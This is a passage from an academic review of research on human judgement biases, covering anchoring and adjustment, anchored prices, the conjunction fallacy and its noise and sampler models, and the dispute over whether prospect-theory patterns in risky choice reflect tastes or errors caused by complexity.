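After enough steps, the answer no longer depends on the anchor. Statisticians use the same procedure, the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, on problems too complex to solve exactly. Lieder and colleagues' argument requires only a method that improves an estimate gradually, with each step helping less than the one before. They do not claim that the brain runs Metropolis-Hastings.

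On average, each step removes a roughly constant share of the remaining gap, so the bias shrinks geometrically:

bias after t steps ≈ (a − x) × r^t

Here a is the anchor, x is the correct value and r is the share of the gap that remains after each step. The cost of time grows by the same amount with every step, so the best number of steps is:

t* = argmin over t of ( expected error after t steps + γ × t )

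"Argmin" picks the t for which the total is smallest, and γ (gamma) is the cost of one step.

A simplified example illustrates this. Suppose that anchors are typically 20 units from the correct value, that each step removes 20 per cent of the remaining gap, and that a person loses 1 point for each unit of error and 0.5 points for each step. The first step removes 4 units of error and is clearly worth taking. The tenth removes 0.54 units and is only just worth taking. The eleventh would remove 0.43 units, saving less than the 0.5 points lost by taking it. The person should therefore stop after ten steps, with a bias of about 2.1 units. Ten more steps would reduce the bias to 0.2 units but raise the total loss from 7.1 to 10.2 points.

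The person has to choose the number of steps in advance because they don't know how far away the correct value is. If the anchor is 40 units away, ten steps leave a bias of about 4.3. Someone who knew the distance would take 13 steps and reduce the bias to 2.2. If time becomes more valuable and each step carries a penalty of 1, the best number of steps for a typical anchor falls to seven, and the bias for that anchor rises to about 4.2.

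The model therefore predicts that the bias grows in proportion to the anchor's distance from the correct value, and that it is larger when time is more valuable and smaller when errors matter more. Some evidence supports the prediction about distance. In 1989, Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker had business students add 400 to the last three digits of their phone number and say whether Attila the Hun was defeated in Europe before or after the resulting year. The students' estimates of the date rose in a roughly straight line as the anchors went from about 500 to 1300. But in 1994, Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson found that making an already unrealistic anchor more extreme has less effect than the same change to a realistic one. The simple formula does not predict this levelling off. Perhaps people discard an absurd number and start somewhere else.

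### Charging people for time and for errors

The same team tested the other two predictions in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues, 2018). Participants saw ten past departure times for a bus route, then predicted when a commuter who had just reached the stop would leave. Each prediction was worth up to 100 points, which the researchers converted into money. In some rounds participants lost 30 points per second taken, in others they lost 10 points per unit of error, and in the rest they faced both penalties or neither.

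In the first experiment, 24 people, not counting six the researchers excluded, chose their own starting points. In the second, with 43 people after exclusions, participants first said whether the commuter would leave before or after a stated time. The researchers estimated what share of the distance from the starting point to the correct value people covered:

| What cost participants points | Own starting point | Supplied anchor |
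|---|---|---|
| Neither time nor errors | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Errors only | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time only | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Both | 42.5% | 32.0% |

As predicted, people adjusted more when errors were heavily penalized and less when time was, whether or not they had been given an anchor. This is a successful relaxation test, because the bias changed with the penalty for thinking longer. But the test used only two levels of each penalty, so it cannot show whether people fine-tune their effort or just switch between a quick answer and a careful one. People also adjusted more than predicted when only time was penalized. The best-scoring strategy was then to click immediately without adjusting, but they still covered a fifth to a quarter of the distance. Perhaps they cared about being right even when it earned them nothing.

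The percentages also probably exaggerate the bias. Each departure time depended partly on chance, so even an ideal predictor would have guessed too late when the bus left unusually early and too early when it left unusually late. The analysis counts this unavoidable error as insufficient adjustment. The differences between conditions are therefore better evidence than the percentages.

The supplied anchors also had less influence than the model might suggest. Each was three minutes after the scheduled time of either the first or the second bus, and on the example route the buses were 20 minutes apart. If people had started at those times and covered the average of about 28 per cent of the distance, the two sets of predictions would have differed by about 14 minutes. They differed by about two, at 10.0 and 12.1 minutes. The researchers estimated that the starting points for the two sets were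 only three minutes apart. People seem to have started mainly from their own idea of a typical delay, which the supplied anchor shifted only a little.

### Why rewards often fail to help

If people anchor to save effort, it is puzzling that Tversky and Kahneman's payments made no difference. In 2005, Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich found that money increased adjustment when people supplied their own anchor. For example, someone asked for the boiling point of water on Mount Everest may start from 100°C and adjust downwards. Money made no detectable difference when the experimenter supplied the anchor, so Epley and Gilovich concluded that supplied anchors work differently. One proposal is that comparing a quantity with a number brings to mind facts that fit that number.

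Lieder and colleagues explain the difference without a second mechanism. They found that people knew much more about the quantities in the experiments with self-generated anchors. Someone with little idea of the answer finds values on either side of the anchor about equally plausible, so many adjustments go in the wrong direction and extra steps achieve little. To test this, they fitted the model to the questions with self-generated anchors, which gave five steps without payment and nine with it. They then applied the same numbers of steps to the questions with supplied anchors. The model predicted that people would cover 44 per cent of the distance with or without payment, matching the finding that payment did not help.

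Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson reported in 2010 that money reduced anchoring more when experimenters told people whether the correct value was above or below the anchor than when they asked. The model predicts the direction of this difference but not the sizes of the reductions. In its simulation, payment reduced anchoring by 42 per cent overall, compared with 8 per cent in the experiment. To fit these results, the model needed 5 steps without payment and 1,000 with it, but only 8 for one set of questions with self-generated anchors. Lieder and colleagues note that a few large steps can have the same effect as many small ones, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, a model this flexible can fit many results, so each good fit is weaker evidence for it.

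The evidence on mental effort and time pressure is weaker. In 2006, Epley and Gilovich reported that people covered 72 per cent of the distance from their own anchor while holding eight letters in memory, and 101 per cent otherwise. In 2022, Lukas Röseler and others reran experiments by Epley and Gilovich and found that neither a memory load nor a warning about the bias changed the size of the anchoring effect.

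Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, then tested time pressure directly in four studies with 898 people. If people move steadily away from the anchor until they stop too soon, less time should leave their estimates closer to it, but the studies could not confirm this. In two of the studies, which used a visual scale or a choice between two answers to allow faster responses, the anchoring effect itself disappeared. Röseler and colleagues recommend abandoning this version of the theory, though they still think some kind of adjustment model is the most promising approach.

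Lieder and colleagues' model lets estimates move in either direction, but it also predicts that less time means more anchoring, so these results count against it too. Its defenders could reply that the participants knew so little that a bit more time barely helped. That may be true, but it would make the theory hard to test with deadlines. So far, experiments that charge people for time support the theory, but experiments that limit their time do not.

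### Where the anchor comes from

Even if the model is right about adjustment, it does not explain why people start where they do. Any agent that improves an estimate step by step, with each step taking time or effort, may do best to stop while its starting point still affects the estimate. This part of anchoring comes from a limit that all realistic agents share, but no such limit forces an agent to start from a number on a wheel of fortune. A computer program could ignore the wheel and start from its own best guess.

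Lieder and colleagues offer several reasons why starting from a supplied number may be sensible. In ordinary conversation, someone who asks whether a quantity is more or less than 50 probably thinks that 50 is a reasonable guess. The supplied number may also be the only one in mind, and finding a better one takes effort. Sometimes the supplied number is closer to the truth than people's own guesses. When the team asked people online to date Attila's defeat without an anchor, their estimates averaged about AD 950. The correct date is 451, and most of the anchors based on phone numbers were closer to it than that average. These arguments are weakest for the wheel of fortune, where people can see that the number is random, and Lieder and colleagues accept that it is an open question whether people choose their anchors rationally.

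*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a review that combines the results of many studies, finds a large overall effect even after allowing for the tendency of journals to publish positive results. But the effect seems to be smaller, or absent, when the anchor is a random number, so people may be better at ignoring irrelevant numbers than the wheel of fortune experiment suggests. When an anchor might carry information, an ideal agent would also move its estimate towards it, so some of what psychologists measure as anchoring may not be an error.

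### Anchored prices

Anchoring is harder to explain when the question has no correct answer. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product at a dollar price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers had real consequences, because a random draw decided which answer would count, and each student could end up buying one product.

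Students with numbers in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. The social security number made a statistically significant difference to the offers for all six products. The amounts were therefore partly arbitrary, but the rankings were not, since more than 95 per cent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and a highly rated wine above an ordinary one.

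One objection is that the students did not know how much they would enjoy the products, so in a second experiment 132 people listened to an unpleasant 30-second noise before putting a price on hearing it again. Some were first asked whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. They then stated the smallest payment they would accept to hear the noise for 10, 30 and 60 seconds, answering three times for each length. The average was 40 cents in the 10-cent group and 60 cents in the 50-cent group. The difference persisted as people heard the noise repeatedly.

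Later studies have found weaker effects on prices. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, note that classic estimation tasks replicate well, while results for preferences have been inconsistent. Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of what people would pay or accept for something, and found a moderate correlation between anchors and prices, weaker than the early studies had reported. They also found stronger effects when the anchor was not random, and no clear effect of financial incentives. A separate large experiment found no anchoring effect on people's valuations of a bottle of wine after they had considered selling it at a price they could see was random. The threefold difference in offers for the keyboard is therefore a poor guide to how much a random number usually matters.

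### Limited adjustment or no settled value

Limited adjustment could explain an anchored price if the student has a value for the keyboard but stops adjusting before she reaches it. Ariely and colleagues propose instead that people have only a range of acceptable prices. Suppose a student would consider anything from $5 to $30 reasonable for an ordinary wine, and anything from $10 to $50 for a rare one. $25 falls within both ranges, so her preferences don't determine whether she accepts either wine at that price. If she happens to accept the ordinary wine at $25, she will then price the rare one above $25 to be consistent. Her later answers therefore depend partly on one arbitrary choice, even though they look as if they come from stable values.

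These explanations make different predictions about what happens when people think for longer. If people stop adjusting too soon, more thought should bring their prices closer to their real value and weaken the anchor. If every price in the range is equally acceptable, they have nothing to adjust towards and may keep their first answer. The effect persisted in the noise experiment, which fits the second explanation better, although people who started each new estimate from their previous answer could also stay biased for a long time. The failure of incentives is less informative, because the adjustment model also predicts that rewards do little when people are very uncertain.

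Limited adjustment seems a plausible explanation for some errors about facts, such as the estimates made under a five-second limit, but a poor explanation for anchored prices. In the pricing experiments, the anchor may have helped create the value that people stated. Ariely and colleagues point out in *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* that if people don't reliably know what they like, economists cannot assume that voluntary trades make them better off.

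It also limits what an observer can learn from a price. An observer who knew the student's anchor could correct for it and work out her true price for the keyboard, but only if she had a single true price rather than a range. Her ranking of the keyboard above the trackball is better evidence of what she wants. Nearly all the students agreed on that ranking despite their different anchors, so the random numbers cannot have produced it.

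## The conjunction fallacy and noisy probability judgement

An anchored estimate is wrong about a single quantity. When two estimates contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if nobody knows the correct answers. The best-known example is the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things more likely to be true together than one of them is alone.

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, demonstrated the conjunction fallacy with a fictional woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she cared about discrimination and social justice and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The researchers asked 142 Canadian students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85 per cent chose the second option.

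This breaks one of the simplest rules of probability:

P(A and B) ≤ P(B)

Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so Linda cannot be more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. A conjunction is never more likely than either of its parts, however likely each part is and whether or not the parts are connected.

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how closely Linda resembles a typical member of each group, a heuristic they called representativeness. When other students ranked a list of descriptions by resemblance, 85 per cent put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". The average rankings for resemblance and probability were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.98. When the researchers left out the character sketch and said only that Linda was a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone obeyed the rule.

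### Did people misunderstand the question?

Next to "bank teller and feminist", the words "bank teller" might seem to mean "bank teller but not a feminist". The popular answer would then be reasonable. Tversky and Kahneman tried several other versions of the question to rule this out:

| Version of the question | Share who made the error |
|---|---|
| Which statement is more probable? | 85% of 142 |
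| Rate each statement, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 57% of 75 |
| Which would you bet on to win an imaginary $10? | 56% of 60 |
| Rate each original statement (graduate students who had taken statistics courses) | 36% of 64 |

Another experiment avoided the words "and" and "probability". Students imagined or watched 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones, and could win $25 if a sequence they had chosen appeared. One option was red-green-red-red-red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, so the shorter sequence appears whenever the longer one does. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the longer sequence, whose mix of colours is closer to that of the die.

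The error also appears when each person sees only one of the statements. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, some participants rated how probable it was that Linda is a bank teller, and others that she is a feminist bank teller. The average ratings were 2.43 and 3.38 respectively on a six-point scale. The gap can't be due to participants contrasting the two statements, but no individual contradicted themselves either.

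Gigerenzer objected that if probability means long-run frequency, the rules of probability do not apply to a single case such as Linda's job. He and Ralph Hertwig suggested that people would reason correctly if asked how many of a group of women like Linda are bank tellers and how many are feminist bank tellers.

Tversky and Kahneman had already tried something similar, asking students what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. In 65 per cent of answers, the second figure was higher. When they asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, this dropped to 25 per cent. In their 1996 reply to Gigerenzer, Kahneman and Tversky argued that counting people makes it easier to see that one group lies inside the other. Their explanation fits the survey better than Gigerenzer's does, because a percentage of men surveyed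 is already a frequency, and most students still got it wrong.

*Surprisingly Rational* (Costello and Watts, 2012) reports that later studies found error rates of 20 to 40 per cent with frequency questions, and 10 to 50 per cent when they used bets or spelled out the alternatives. The original wording probably inflated the error rate, but people still make the error when the question is better worded.

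### Counting memories and misreading some

Costello and Watts argue that people follow probability theory but make random mistakes. In their model, a person judges how often it rains by going through remembered days and counting the rainy ones. The person misreads each memory with probability d, taking a dry day for a rainy one or the reverse.

Suppose that a proportion p of the remembered days were really rainy. The person correctly counts a share 1 − d of these, and wrongly counts a share d of the dry days. On average, the estimate is therefore:

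(1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

Random misreading pulls estimates towards 0.5. If d is 0.1, a true probability of 0.9 becomes 0.82 and a true probability of 0.1 becomes 0.18. The error is systematic because a rare event has few real cases to miss and many other cases to count by mistake. This would also explain why people's estimates for several mutually exclusive possibilities tend to add up to too much. With four equally likely possibilities, each estimate averages 0.30 instead of 0.25, for a total of 1.2 instead of 1.

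If d is the same for every statement, the average estimate for a conjunction cannot be higher than the average for either part. Individual estimates vary, so the conjunction will sometimes be rated more probable than one of its parts, but no more than half the time. That is too rare to explain the Linda problem, where 85 per cent of participants rated the conjunction as more probable.

Costello and Watts (2016), in *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates*, therefore allow more noise for conjunctions. Deciding whether a remembered person was both a bank teller and a feminist takes two judgements, and either can go wrong. Suppose the true probability is 0.10 that Linda is a bank teller and 0.05 that she is both, with d at 0.1 for the single statement and 0.2 for the conjunction:

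- Bank teller: 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.1 = 0.18
- Feminist bank teller: 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.2 = 0.23

The less likely statement now gets the higher estimate on average.

This example adds more noise for the conjunction than the data suggest. When Costello and Watts fitted the model to two sets of experiments, d was 0.05 for single statements and higher for conjunctions by only 0.015 in one set and 0.04 in the other. With the smaller increase, the averages in the example would be 0.14 for bank teller and 0.11 for the conjunction, which is the correct order. The order would reverse only if the person thought that Linda was at least 86 per cent likely to be a feminist if she is a bank teller. A probability that high is plausible for Linda, but not for most pairs of statements.

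One of those sets came from the psychologists John Fisk and Nick Pidgeon, who used ten stories, including Linda's. People made the error 61 per cent of the time when one part of the conjunction was likely and the other unlikely, 37 per cent when both were likely and 30 per cent when both were unlikely. The model gave 57, 32 and 31 per cent. The match is less impressive than it looks because Costello and Watts chose the best-fitting true probability for each of the 29 conjunctions. Even with this fitting, the model gave only 66 per cent for the conjunction with the highest error rate, which was 84 per cent.

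### Four estimates that should cancel out

The most distinctive prediction concerns a combination of four estimates. Probability theory requires that:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) = 0

If d is the same for all four estimates, noise shrinks each probability by the same proportion and then adds d. Two of the estimates are added and two are subtracted, so the errors cancel out. For example, suppose A has a probability of 0.6 and B has a probability of 0.3, while the probability of both is 0.2 and the probability of at least one is 0.7. With d at 0.1, the average estimates are 0.58, 0.34, 0.26 and 0.66. All four are wrong, but 0.58 + 0.34 − 0.26 − 0.66 is still zero.

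Costello and Watts tested this by asking 83 people to estimate how likely various kinds of weather were on a random day in Ireland. The estimates broke the conjunction rule 49 per cent of the time, yet the combination averaged 0.66 on a 100-point scale. The error rate was about the same whether people gave a probability or a number of days out of 100. This result also counts against Gigerenzer's objection, since weather is a repeated event.

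A second experiment, with 66 people after exclusions, gave less tidy results. The same combination averaged −3.9, and another that should also be zero averaged 3.8. Costello and Watts emphasise that the two together average almost exactly zero, but each was some way from zero. The results for six further combinations, in which the noise should not cancel, are more impressive. Four should equal d and averaged between 22.5 and 26.5 points. The other two should equal twice d and averaged 48.7 and 52.7. Taken literally, these results mean that people misread about a quarter of their memories, five times the rate that best fitted the data in the later paper.

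A simple averaging rule can make the errors cancel, although Costello and Watts argued that no heuristic could, because it would need to have the rules of probability built in. Suppose people estimate "A and B" by averaging the two separate probabilities with three quarters of the weight on the lower one, and "A or B" with three quarters on the higher one. For probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, this gives 0.375 and 0.525, which add up to 0.9, the same as 0.6 + 0.3. P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) is therefore zero, even though the person has ignored how A and B are related.

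The 2016 paper acknowledges this and looks for other ways to distinguish the two explanations. If judgements of "and" and "or" carry extra noise, the combination should be slightly positive when both events are likely and slightly negative when both are unlikely. The weather data had the predicted sign in 19 of 24 cases. The averaging rule doesn't predict this pattern. It also implies that at least half of people should make the error for every conjunction with unequal parts, but fewer than 10 per cent made it for some of Fisk and Pidgeon's pairs. The noise model therefore does better than averaging, but a result near zero doesn't prove that people follow probability theory.

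### Small samples and a cautious correction

Zhu, Sanborn and Chater (2020), in *The Bayesian Sampler*, reach almost the same formula without assuming that anyone misreads a memory. They suppose that people judge a probability by remembering or imagining a few cases. Someone who has thrown one ball at a coconut and hit it should not conclude that they will always hit it. A sensible estimate combines the small sample with a prior, meaning what the person expected before seeing any cases. In this model, the prior works like β (beta) imaginary successes and β imaginary failures added to the sample. With N real cases, the average estimate is:

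(Np + β) / (N + 2β)

If β is 1, a single hit gives an estimate of two thirds instead of certainty.

On average, this is the same as the noise model with d equal to β / (N + 2β). If β is 1, eight samples for "bank teller" give an average estimate of 0.18. If the harder question leaves time for only three samples, the average estimate for "feminist bank teller" is 0.23. Both values match the earlier example.

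The two models lead to different views of human judgement. Misreading memories is a fault, while correcting for a small sample makes estimates more accurate overall. Zhu and colleagues argue that people give up some consistency in return for this accuracy.

But an agent with small samples can avoid the error. If it used the same sample for both questions, it could never count more feminist bank tellers than bank tellers. Zhu and colleagues describe a slightly different prior that would keep average estimates consistent without difficult calculation. They suggest that people use one simple correction for everything because it is often unclear whether a question is about one event or two. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* presents a successor to their model that, without the prior, still produces anchoring but not the conjunction fallacy. This supports the view that the error comes from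 the prior rather than from small samples. All realistic agents therefore have to work with limited samples, but they may not all correct for them in this way.

### Trying to tell the models apart

The two models differ on conditional probabilities, such as the chance that it is icy given that it is frosty. In the noise model, a person counts the days that were both icy and frosty and divides by the number of frosty days, misreading some memories in both counts. In the sampler, the person thinks only of frosty days and asks how many were icy. If ice and frost each occur on 10 per cent of days, and occur together on 8 per cent, the true answer is 0.8. With d at 0.1, the noise model gives about 0.43 and the sampler 0.74.

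Zhu and colleagues asked 59 people about "icy" and "frosty" weather, which are both rare and usually go together, and about "normal" and "typical" weather, which are both common. For each pair, they combined the estimates in four ways that should each average zero under the noise model. Seven of the eight averages differed from zero in the direction the sampler predicted. The sampler best fitted the average answers of 40 people, the noise model those of 18, and plain counting those of the remaining person.

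In another experiment, 84 people judged pairs of events with weaker connections, such as cold and rain. Their judgements of the combinations did not distinguish the models. The sampler fitted the average answers of 52 people better, but the noise model fitted the full spread of individual answers better if people could draw 24 or more samples. The sampler's advantage in these experiments may also come from how it treats conditional probability rather than from its prior. As Zhu and colleagues point out, a noise model in which people thought only of frosty days would make the same average predictions.

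*Noise in Cognition*, a 2025 review, points to another difference. When people answer the same question several times, their answers vary most for probabilities near 0.5. The sampler predicts this, because a small sample is least predictable when both outcomes are equally likely. The original noise model predicts the same variation at every probability, because in it people go through every memory and only the misreadings change. But in the 2016 version people draw a random sample of memories, which should also make answers vary most near 0.5.

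Some researchers explain the fallacy with the mathematics of quantum theory, in which answering one question can change the answer to the next. *Quantum-like Cognition in Process Theories* (2026) demonstrates that both quantum and ordinary models can reproduce the Linda results if they allow this kind of influence, and that those results do little to narrow down the possible models.

### Where resemblance comes in

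Costello and Watts reject resemblance as the cause of the error, citing experiments that Igor Gavanski and David Roskos-Ewoldsen published in 1991. People broke the conjunction rule just as often when asked about aliens on imaginary planets, for whom they had no stereotype. They also broke it when the two parts concerned different people, such as Linda being a feminist and Bill playing jazz. The error therefore does not require resemblance to a single type of person.

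Judging by resemblance may still contribute in Linda's case. Nobody has memories of Linda to count, so a person has to decide which remembered people are relevant, and similarity is an obvious guide. Some memory models already work this way. In Minerva-DM, for example, a person counts every memory similar enough to the description, including some that match only part of it. Judging by resemblance and counting noisy memories could be parts of the same process.

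Crupi and Tentori (2016), in *Noisy Probability Judgment, the Conjunction Fallacy, and Rationality*, argue that people favour a conjunction because the evidence supports the added part, not because their judgements are noisy. Suppose someone thinks that Linda, if she is a bank teller, is more likely to own an umbrella than to be a feminist. To be consistent, they must also think "bank teller with an umbrella" more likely than "feminist bank teller". In experiments, people have reversed this kind of order. The simple sampler cannot produce this reversal, because pulling estimates towards 0.5 keeps them in the same order. Costello and Watts replied that their model can produce it with suitable settings. In other data, the error was less common when the evidence supported the added part more strongly, which counts against Crupi and Tentori's explanation.

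Another of Tversky and Kahneman's results is hard to explain by noisy counting alone. They showed 58 students two arguments about Linda. One explained that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, and the other said that Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller. The second convinced 65 per cent of the students, even though they did not have to count anything or discover the rule for themselves. For the die problem, 76 per cent of another group accepted the correct argument, so people can recognise this kind of reasoning when no vivid description favours the wrong answer.

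The correction test also suggests that the conjunction fallacy is a real mistake. When Tversky and Kahneman showed a group of doctors that they had made it when judging patients' symptoms, most were surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

Every realistic agent has limited data and an imperfect memory, so its separate estimates will sometimes contradict one another. But no data is needed to see that "feminist bank teller" can't be more probable than "bank teller", and a very simple program could apply that rule. Breaking it with both statements in view looks like a human limit or an idiosyncratic error. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) found that language models' estimates can contradict one another too, but these models are a poor test of whether the error is specific to humans, because they learn from human writing.

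### Base rates as a check on noise

Base-rate neglect means giving too little weight to how common something is in general when judging a particular case. Costello and Watts say their model does not address it, and one well-known result suggests that noise would not be enough to explain it.

In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman described a study in which people judged the probability that a man was an engineer rather than a lawyer. Some knew that he came from a group in which 70 per cent were engineers, and others knew that the figure was 30 per cent. With no other information, they correctly answered 0.7 and 0.3. But after reading a description that said only that he was able, motivated and well liked, which was no help in guessing his job, both sets of people answered 0.5.

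With d at 0.1, noise would change 0.7 to 0.66 and 0.3 to 0.34. For both to become 0.5, d would have to be 0.5, which would mean that each memory is no more informative than a coin toss. But these people had just been told the proportions, and could use them correctly until they read the description. Perhaps they assumed that the researchers would not have included the description unless it mattered. Otherwise, they most likely stopped considering how common engineers were and instead judged whether the man sounded like one, and he sounded equally like an engineer and a lawyer.

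## Risky choice: preference or difficulty

People choosing between gambles often know the exact odds, so they don't need to estimate them from memory or resemblance. They still seem to treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. The rules of probability show which answer to the Linda problem is wrong, but not how much a person should pay for a 10 per cent chance of $25, because people may simply like or dislike risk. Researchers therefore disagree about whether the best-known patterns in risky choice are tastes, or errors that people make because gambles are hard to value.

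### Prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between gambles. It departs from expected utility theory in two main ways. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss counts for more than a gain of the same size. They also multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight instead of by its probability. For a gamble with a single prize, this gives:

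V = w(p) × v(x)

Here v(x) is how good or bad the change x seems to the person, and w(p) is the weight the person puts on probability p. w(p) is larger than p for small probabilities and smaller than p for large ones. Psychologists call this probability weighting.

Probability weighting leads to what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern. People pay more than the average winnings for an unlikely gain, as buyers of lottery tickets do, but less than the average for a likely gain. Their attitude to risk reverses with losses. They pay more than the average loss to escape an unlikely loss, as buyers of insurance do, but would rather risk a likely loss than accept a smaller certain one. Someone who simply disliked risk would avoid it in all four cases.

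The greater weight on losses is called loss aversion. An even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 is worth $1 on average, yet many people turn it down. Expected utility theory has trouble explaining this. It usually attributes caution to the fact that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, but a gain or loss this small barely changes most people's wealth.

### How imprecise perception could produce the pattern

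In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) propose that people avoid small risks because their brains represent the numbers imprecisely. They compare this imprecision to errors in judging brightness or loudness. In their model, people's choices are biased, but they follow the best rule available to someone who perceives the gamble this imprecisely.

A simplified example applies the same idea to probabilities. Suppose a person has only a rough sense of how large a probability is, and the probabilities they encounter average 50 per cent. A very low impression is then more likely to be too low than too high, so the best guess lies somewhere between the impression and 50 per cent. If the person puts 80 per cent of the weight on the impression, the average guess is:

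0.8 × p + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8p + 0.1

This is the same line that Costello and Watts's model gives for someone who misreads one memory in ten. It produces all four parts of the fourfold pattern:

| Gamble | Average result | Value if p is read as 0.8p + 0.1 | Apparent attitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning $25 | $2.50 | $4.50 | Likes risk |
| 90% chance of winning $25 | $22.50 | $20.50 | Dislikes risk |
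| 10% chance of losing $25 | −$2.50 | −$4.50 | Dislikes risk |
| 90% chance of losing $25 | −$22.50 | −$20.50 | Likes risk |

The person in this example has no feelings about risk. The line can't hold at the extremes, though, since it would make a prize with no chance of being won worth $2.50. People presumably recognise that 0 per cent means impossible and 100 per cent means certain.

Imprecise perception of the payoffs can make people cautious in a similar way. Suppose a person's sense of an amount of money grows a little more slowly than the amount itself, say in proportion to the amount raised to the power 0.9. An even chance of $20 is worth $10 on average, but this person would need a prize of about $21.60 to find the gamble as good as a certain $10.

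In *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2022), the same team asked people how much they would pay for various gambles. They found the fourfold pattern, and that people's apparent attitude to risk depended on the size of the prize. The amount of noise in their model was consistent with other evidence on how people judge numbers and probabilities. This makes the explanation more convincing, because the team did not invent a limit just to fit these choices.

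Oprea (2024) recounts in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* that Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber derived the pattern in 2023 from people's doubts about their own calculations. Someone unsure what a gamble is worth relies partly on a default answer, and so responds too little to the actual odds.

Every physical agent measures things with limited precision, but the words "10 per cent" are exact. A pocket calculator would give $2.50 as the expected value of the first gamble in the table. If these explanations are right, the imprecision comes from how the brain turns symbols into a sense of size, so it is a human limit rather than one shared by all realistic agents.

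### Gambles with the risk removed

If people show the fourfold pattern because gambles are hard to value, they should also show it with riskless payments that are just as hard to value. Oprea tested this by describing each gamble as 100 boxes of money. In one task, 90 boxes held $25 and ten held nothing. In the gamble, a participant received the contents of one box chosen at random. In its mirror, as Oprea called it, the participant received the total in all the boxes divided by 100, which is $22.50 for certain. The boxes looked the same in both versions. Valuing this mirror at anything other than $22.50 is a mistake, whatever the participant feels about risk.

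In the main experiment, 184 people valued 12 gambles and their mirrors by choosing between each one and a list of alternatives. The fourfold pattern appeared in both, and was 97 per cent as strong for mirrors as for gambles. Loss aversion was about 80 per cent as strong for mirrors. On average, people required larger prizes than they needed to break even, even though this meant refusing a certain gain. The mirror of an even chance of winning $14 or losing $10, for example, pays $2 for certain.

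People who showed the pattern more strongly with mirrors also tended to show it more strongly with gambles (correlation 0.62). Only 14 per cent showed it with gambles but not with mirrors. Three quarters said they used the same or mostly similar strategies for both.

Arithmetic does not seem to have been the main obstacle, because using four boxes instead of 100 made little difference. Oprea suspects that the effort lies in working out how to approach the problem, so many people settle for a rough guess. In a version with students and stakes five times as high, the fourfold pattern was weaker for both gambles and mirrors, as one would expect if the pattern came from saving effort. But the participants and the stakes changed together, so it isn't clear which mattered. Among the students, loss aversion was only 54 per cent as strong with mirrors as with gambles.

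When Oprea switched from a list of choices to a different pricing procedure, the values people gave changed about four times as much as when he removed the risk. He concluded that the classic patterns are largely mistakes caused by complexity, and that policymakers should not treat them as tastes. By complexity he means the effort or difficulty of working out what something is worth. He has since used the same approach with Enke and Graeber to study delayed payments.

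### The dispute over the mirrors

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025), in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment*, reanalysed Oprea's data and argued that his experiment had confused participants. The participants had answered four practice questions about how a gamble pays and four about how a mirror pays, and 75 per cent got at least one wrong. The other 25 per cent mostly valued mirrors at exactly the amount the mirrors paid, but valued gambles as prospect theory predicts.

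On the blog Data Colada, Simonsohn added that 21 per cent of Oprea's participants gave incoherent answers, such as valuing a 10 per cent chance of $25 above a 90 per cent chance of it. Even among those who got every practice question right, the figure was 12.4 per cent. In earlier studies, it was about 3 per cent.

Simonsohn also pointed out that careless answers can produce what looks like the fourfold pattern. Suppose four people in five value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at $2.50, and the rest pick amounts between $0 and $25 at random, averaging $12.50. The group's average is then 0.8 × $2.50 + 0.2 × $12.50 = $4.50. For a 90 per cent chance of $25, the group's average is $20.50. These averages match the values in the table above, although nobody misperceives a probability. But the median, or middle answer, stays at the correct $2.50 and $22.50.

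In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) answered that his critics' result depended on using the median. Among people who made no errors on the practice questions, the average values of mirrors still followed the fourfold pattern, and about three quarters of the wrong values were off in the direction prospect theory predicts. Both sides can be right about the numbers because, as in the example above, a careless minority can shift the average without moving the median. However, such a minority can't explain why the median values for gambles in the group that made no errors also followed prospect theory.

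Oprea also objected that he had written the practice questions to teach participants, not to test them. They had to correct each wrong answer before continuing, and their error rate for mirrors fell by more than half as they went through the questions. Only 12 per cent of all errors were both made on the last question and of a kind that suggested the participant had confused the two ways of paying.

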